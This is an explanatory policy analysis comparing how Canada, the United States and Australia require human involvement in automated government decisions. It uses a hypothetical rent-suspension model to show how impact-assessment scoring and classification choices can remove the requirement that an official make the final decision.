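The 2023 directive sets the same threshold for human decisions as the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a consultation draft of the later amendments. The table combines the current score bands with the draft's requirements. Some section numbers cited in the current tool do not match the draft, so the final amendments may differ in detail.

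| Level | Score | Expected effects | Who decides | Outside experts | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | Slight, brief and easy to reverse | The system may decide alone | None | The assistant deputy minister in charge |
| II | 26–50% | Moderate, short-term and probably reversible | The system may decide alone | At least one | The assistant deputy minister in charge |
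| III | 51–75% | High and hard to reverse | A person makes the final decision | At least one | The department's deputy head |
| IV | 76–100% | Very high and irreversible | A person makes the final decision | At least two | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

At levels I and II, the draft requires people to take part in quality control and lets them override the system. At levels III and IV, people must also review its decisions or recommendations "for accuracy and appropriateness". From level II upwards, a claimant who loses a benefit should receive an explanation of the main factors behind the result and how officials used it. The woman's explanation should include the payroll record.

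### Scoring the rent suspension

Suppose the hypothetical agency wants its model to suspend payments without an official's involvement. The figures here are estimates for each area because the online questionnaire assigns the actual points.

| Area | Maximum | Estimate | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 22 | 14 | Public scrutiny, disadvantaged claimants, risk of fraud |
| System | 17 | 6 | Built by the agency, but able to trigger actions |
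| Algorithm | 15 | 7 | Hard to explain, but fixed between versions |
| Decision | 8 | 1 | Falls into one category, social assistance |
| Impact | 52 | 36 | Fully automatic, involves judgement, could cost someone her home |
| Data | 55 | 26 | Personal information from several sources |
| Total | 169 | 90 | 53%, level III |

At level III, an official would have to make the final decision. But an assessment gives one level to the whole project, so officials would have to decide all 10,000 cases, including the grants. The agency therefore has a good reason to split the project into two separately assessed systems, one that only grants payments and another that proposes suspensions.

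Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2025) describes software that processes applications for social insurance numbers. The software cannot reject anyone, and a human agent reviews every potential rejection.

The estimate of 90 points is close enough to the boundary between levels II and III that small changes matter. If the agency earned 62 safeguard points, its score would fall to 76.5, or 45%, and the system would drop to level II. The model could then suspend the woman's payments without a human decision. The same deduction moves any raw score between about 86 and 99 from level III to level II. It can therefore remove human decision, the most important safeguard, although it is reasonable to reward an agency for good safeguards.

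Under the tool's instructions, agencies must also choose the lowest-scoring answer when they don't know the correct one. If the invented agency had never studied how long a wrongful suspension affects a family, it would receive fewer points than an agency that had found out. Losing eight points this way would leave it with 82, or 49%, and again put it at level II. Requiring the highest-scoring answer instead would give agencies a reason to investigate.

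Human approval can also lower the score. An earlier version of the questionnaire added three points if a system replaced a human decision. If the current version does the same, an agency with a score of 87 could reduce it to 84, which is level II, by promising that officials would approve each case. The directive would then no longer require that approval.

### An assessment of a real benefit system

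Employment and Social Development Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the department's answers about a model that helped clear a backlog of employment-insurance claims. The model predicted whether recalculating an old claim would raise the benefit, lower it or leave it unchanged. The department planned to close the claims predicted to stay unchanged and give priority to the others. The system scored 27 points, which put it at level II under the older questionnaire, so it needed no direct human involvement. On today's scale, 27 points would be 16%, or level I.

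The department expected about 10% of recalculations to change the benefit and reported that the model identified unchanged claims with 90% accuracy. This figure is of little use to outside readers because the assessment doesn't say what it measures. It could be the share of claims marked as unchanged that really were, in which case a program that marked every claim as unchanged would have done about as well. It could also be the share of unchanged claims that the model found, in which case the model may have been useful.

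The department rated the economic effect on individuals as little or none. It estimated that people wrongly denied an increase would lose a median of C$300 and an average of C$900, which suggests that a few would lose much more than most. Claimants could challenge decisions, but those who didn't know that a recalculation was due could hardly do so.

The department also received two points on the old questionnaire because staff could override the system and one because overrides were logged. It would have earned the same three points even if staff never overrode the system. The 2024 draft improves on this by calling for agencies to document overrides, complaints and unexpected effects and use them to correct the system.

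### What the Canadian public can see

Canada published a register of its federal AI systems in November 2025. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 409 entries, from 42 institutions, and found that 86% of the systems were for internal use. It also found that the register contains much more information about technology and efficiency than about staff discretion, training or uncertainty.

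The label "internal" can be misleading. The invented agency's model would probably count as internal because officials use it, even though it can stop a claimant's rent support. Das and colleagues conclude that the register offers "visibility without contestability", because people can see that a system exists but learn too little to challenge it. They studied the register's entries, not the systems, so an agency may have good human review that the register omits.

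The Government of Canada calls this version of the register an early product for gathering feedback. It compiled the entries from existing records, such as impact assessments and answers to parliamentary questions. If the register lists no system for an agency, the agency may not use one, or nobody may have recorded it. Das and colleagues list the register's fields, which include a system's developer, data sources and results but not its impact level. The register is therefore a poor way to check whether officials make the final decision where they should.

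### The American memorandum

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, on 3 April 2025. It replaced a memorandum from the previous administration. As JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains, the earlier memorandum had separate categories for AI that affected rights and AI that affected safety, while the new one has a single "high-impact" category.

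FairNow, an AI governance company, describes high-impact AI as AI whose output is a "principal basis" for decisions that can materially affect someone's rights, safety or access to critical government services. ML Strategies (2025) lists housing, education, credit and employment among the areas covered. If the score of 0.91 effectively determines whether the woman keeps her rent support, it is a principal basis for the decision even if an official signs the letter.

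The American memorandum's trigger is narrower than Canada's. A summary that an official reads along with five other documents might not be a principal basis for her decision, but the Canadian directive would still cover it. The memorandum also applies only to federal agencies, so it would not have covered MiDAS, a Michigan state system.

A law-firm alert, *Trump Administration Revamps Guidance on Federal Use and Procurement of AI*, lists seven minimum practices for high-impact AI:

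- test the system before using it
- assess its impact
- monitor its performance and any harm
- train the people who operate it
- provide human oversight, intervention and accountability
- offer people remedies or appeals
- consult users and the public and act on what they say

None of the seven requires a person to make the final decision, so the invented agency could let its model suspend payments, have a supervisor watch the totals and offer the woman an appeal. Mondaq's *White House Memorandum Elaborates on Prior Executive Order*, which discusses health care, says that people harmed by a high-impact decision should get timely human review without unnecessary burden. In the rent case, a timely review would have to happen before the next payment is due.

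Agencies had 365 days, until 3 April 2026, to document these practices. They must pause or stop any high-impact AI that doesn't comply, according to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*. However, the agency's own chief AI officer can waive one or more of the practices.

Agencies must publish each waiver with a justification and report it to OMB. They also publish an inventory of their AI uses at least once a year. In December 2024, under the earlier memorandum, agencies listed more than 1,700 uses and marked 227 of them, about one in eight, as affecting rights or safety. These figures show how agencies classified their systems, but not how many decisions the systems made or how many of those decisions were wrong.

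A count of waivers can mislead for the same reason. If an agency waived human oversight for one of its 50 high-impact systems, 98% of them would still follow the rule, even if that one system decided more cases than the other 49 combined. An agency can also avoid needing a waiver by deciding that a system is not high-impact, so auditors should check systems outside the category as well as those with waivers.

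### National security and weapons

M-25-21 does not cover national security systems. In October 2024 the Biden administration issued a separate framework for them, which prohibited some uses and set minimum practices for high-impact ones. It barred AI from making the final determination of a person's immigration status. It also prohibited agencies from removing the human in the loop for actions critical to a presidential decision to use nuclear weapons.

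The immigration rule would protect a visa applicant more clearly than M-25-21 protects the woman with rent support, because it reserves the final decision for a person. But the rule is part of the national security framework, which a president can withdraw without asking Congress. President Trump revoked Biden's main order on AI in January 2025 and told officials to review the policies made under it. The revocation did not by itself cancel the framework, but anyone relying on one of its prohibitions would first need to confirm that the agency concerned still applies it.

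US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires weapons with autonomous functions to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It doesn't require a person to approve every target. A commander might exercise judgment by choosing when and where to switch on a system that then selects targets itself, which is closer to having a human on the loop than in it.

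Senior officials have to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive exempts some systems, including certain supervised defences against incoming missiles, and lets the deputy secretary waive the review for urgent military need. The defensive exemption makes sense where waiting even seconds for approval could lead to deaths.

Canada's directive does not cover national security systems, but the government asks departments to follow every requirement that would not harm national security. A border agency could keep its detection criteria secret and still test its model for bias or have an officer make the final decision. This is good advice because the need for secrecy rarely justifies leaving an official out of the decision.

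### Australia's policy and unfinished reform

Australia's Digital Transformation Agency introduced a policy on government AI in September 2024 and expanded it from 15 December 2025. Agencies must name accountable officials, publish a statement about how they use AI and keep an internal register. They must also assess a use of AI if, for example, it could do more than insignificant harm, would materially influence administrative decisions, or could significantly affect the public without human review.

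The invented agency's model meets all three criteria, so the agency would have to assess it and put someone in charge of it. The policy has no equivalent of Canada's level III, at which an official has to make the final decision. It applies only to AI, so it would not have covered Robodebt's averaging, and it excludes the defence portfolio and the intelligence agencies.

The Commonwealth Ombudsman's 2025 guide partly fills this gap because it also covers simple formulas, but it is only advice. The Ombudsman can investigate a complaint and recommend a remedy, but cannot overturn a suspension.

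Australian social security law allows a department head to use computer programs to make decisions, and treats those decisions as the department head's own. Unlike Germany's general rule on administrative decisions, the provision does not exclude cases in which an official has discretion. An Australian agency could therefore have legal authority to automate the woman's suspension, while a German agency would not.

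Where no such provision applies, requiring a human decision can disadvantage the person it seems to protect. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a man received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt. A majority of the federal appeal judges held that the letter was not a decision, because no official had gone through a mental process of deciding, so the tax office did not have to honour it.

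Australia's royal commission on Robodebt recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions in 2023, and the government began consulting on one in late 2024. A narrower reform takes effect on 10 December 2026. Organisations covered by the Privacy Act, including most federal agencies, will have to explain in their privacy policies when they use personal information in computer programs that make or substantially assist decisions with significant effects on people. Someone affected could then learn that an agency uses such a program, but would not gain a right to have an official decide their case.

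### Who checks the agencies?

| | Canada | United States | Australia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any system that assists or replaces judgement in an administrative decision | AI that is a principal basis for a decision with serious effects | AI that meets one of the policy's criteria |
| Human role | Final decision at levels III and IV | Oversight and human review on appeal | A named person accountable for each use |
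| Publication | Each impact assessment | Inventory, risk determinations and waivers | A general statement, while the register stays internal |
| Enforcement | Measures chosen by the Treasury Board | Agency must pause AI that doesn't comply | Mostly the agency itself, with outside recommendations from the Ombudsman |
| Main exemptions | Tax agency, armed forces, national security systems | National security systems, plus waivers | Defence and intelligence |

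All three governments rely heavily on agencies to classify their own systems. Canada provides one outside check by requiring experts to review systems at level II or higher before they go into use. Under the draft amendments, these experts would also review the impact assessment, so they could question an answer that had moved the rent system from level III to level II. But a system that an agency rates at level I needs no expert review, so nobody outside the agency has to check whether that rating is too low.

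Exceptions are easier to see in the United States, where waivers are supposed to be public. In Canada, a department that can't meet a requirement applies to a government-wide review board for an exception, after the assistant deputy minister in charge of the project has approved the request. The board is more independent than an American agency's own chief AI officer, but the Canadian guide does not mention publishing the board's decisions. The woman would be better protected if an outside body had to approve the exception and publish it.

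Canada's penalties are vague. The 2023 directive allows any measure under the Financial Administration Act that the Treasury Board considers appropriate. The 2024 draft dropped the section on consequences and proposed that the Treasury Board Secretariat monitor departments and publish an annual summary of their reports. The summary could be more useful than a penalty that nobody imposes if it includes the number of level III decisions, the share that officials changed and the errors found in later checks.

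The Button Newsletter reports that Canada plans to cut about 40,000 federal jobs. If the hypothetical agency had only four of the 11 officials it needs to review every case, they would have 3.6 minutes per case instead of ten. A person would still make every final decision, as level III requires, but would have little time to read the file.
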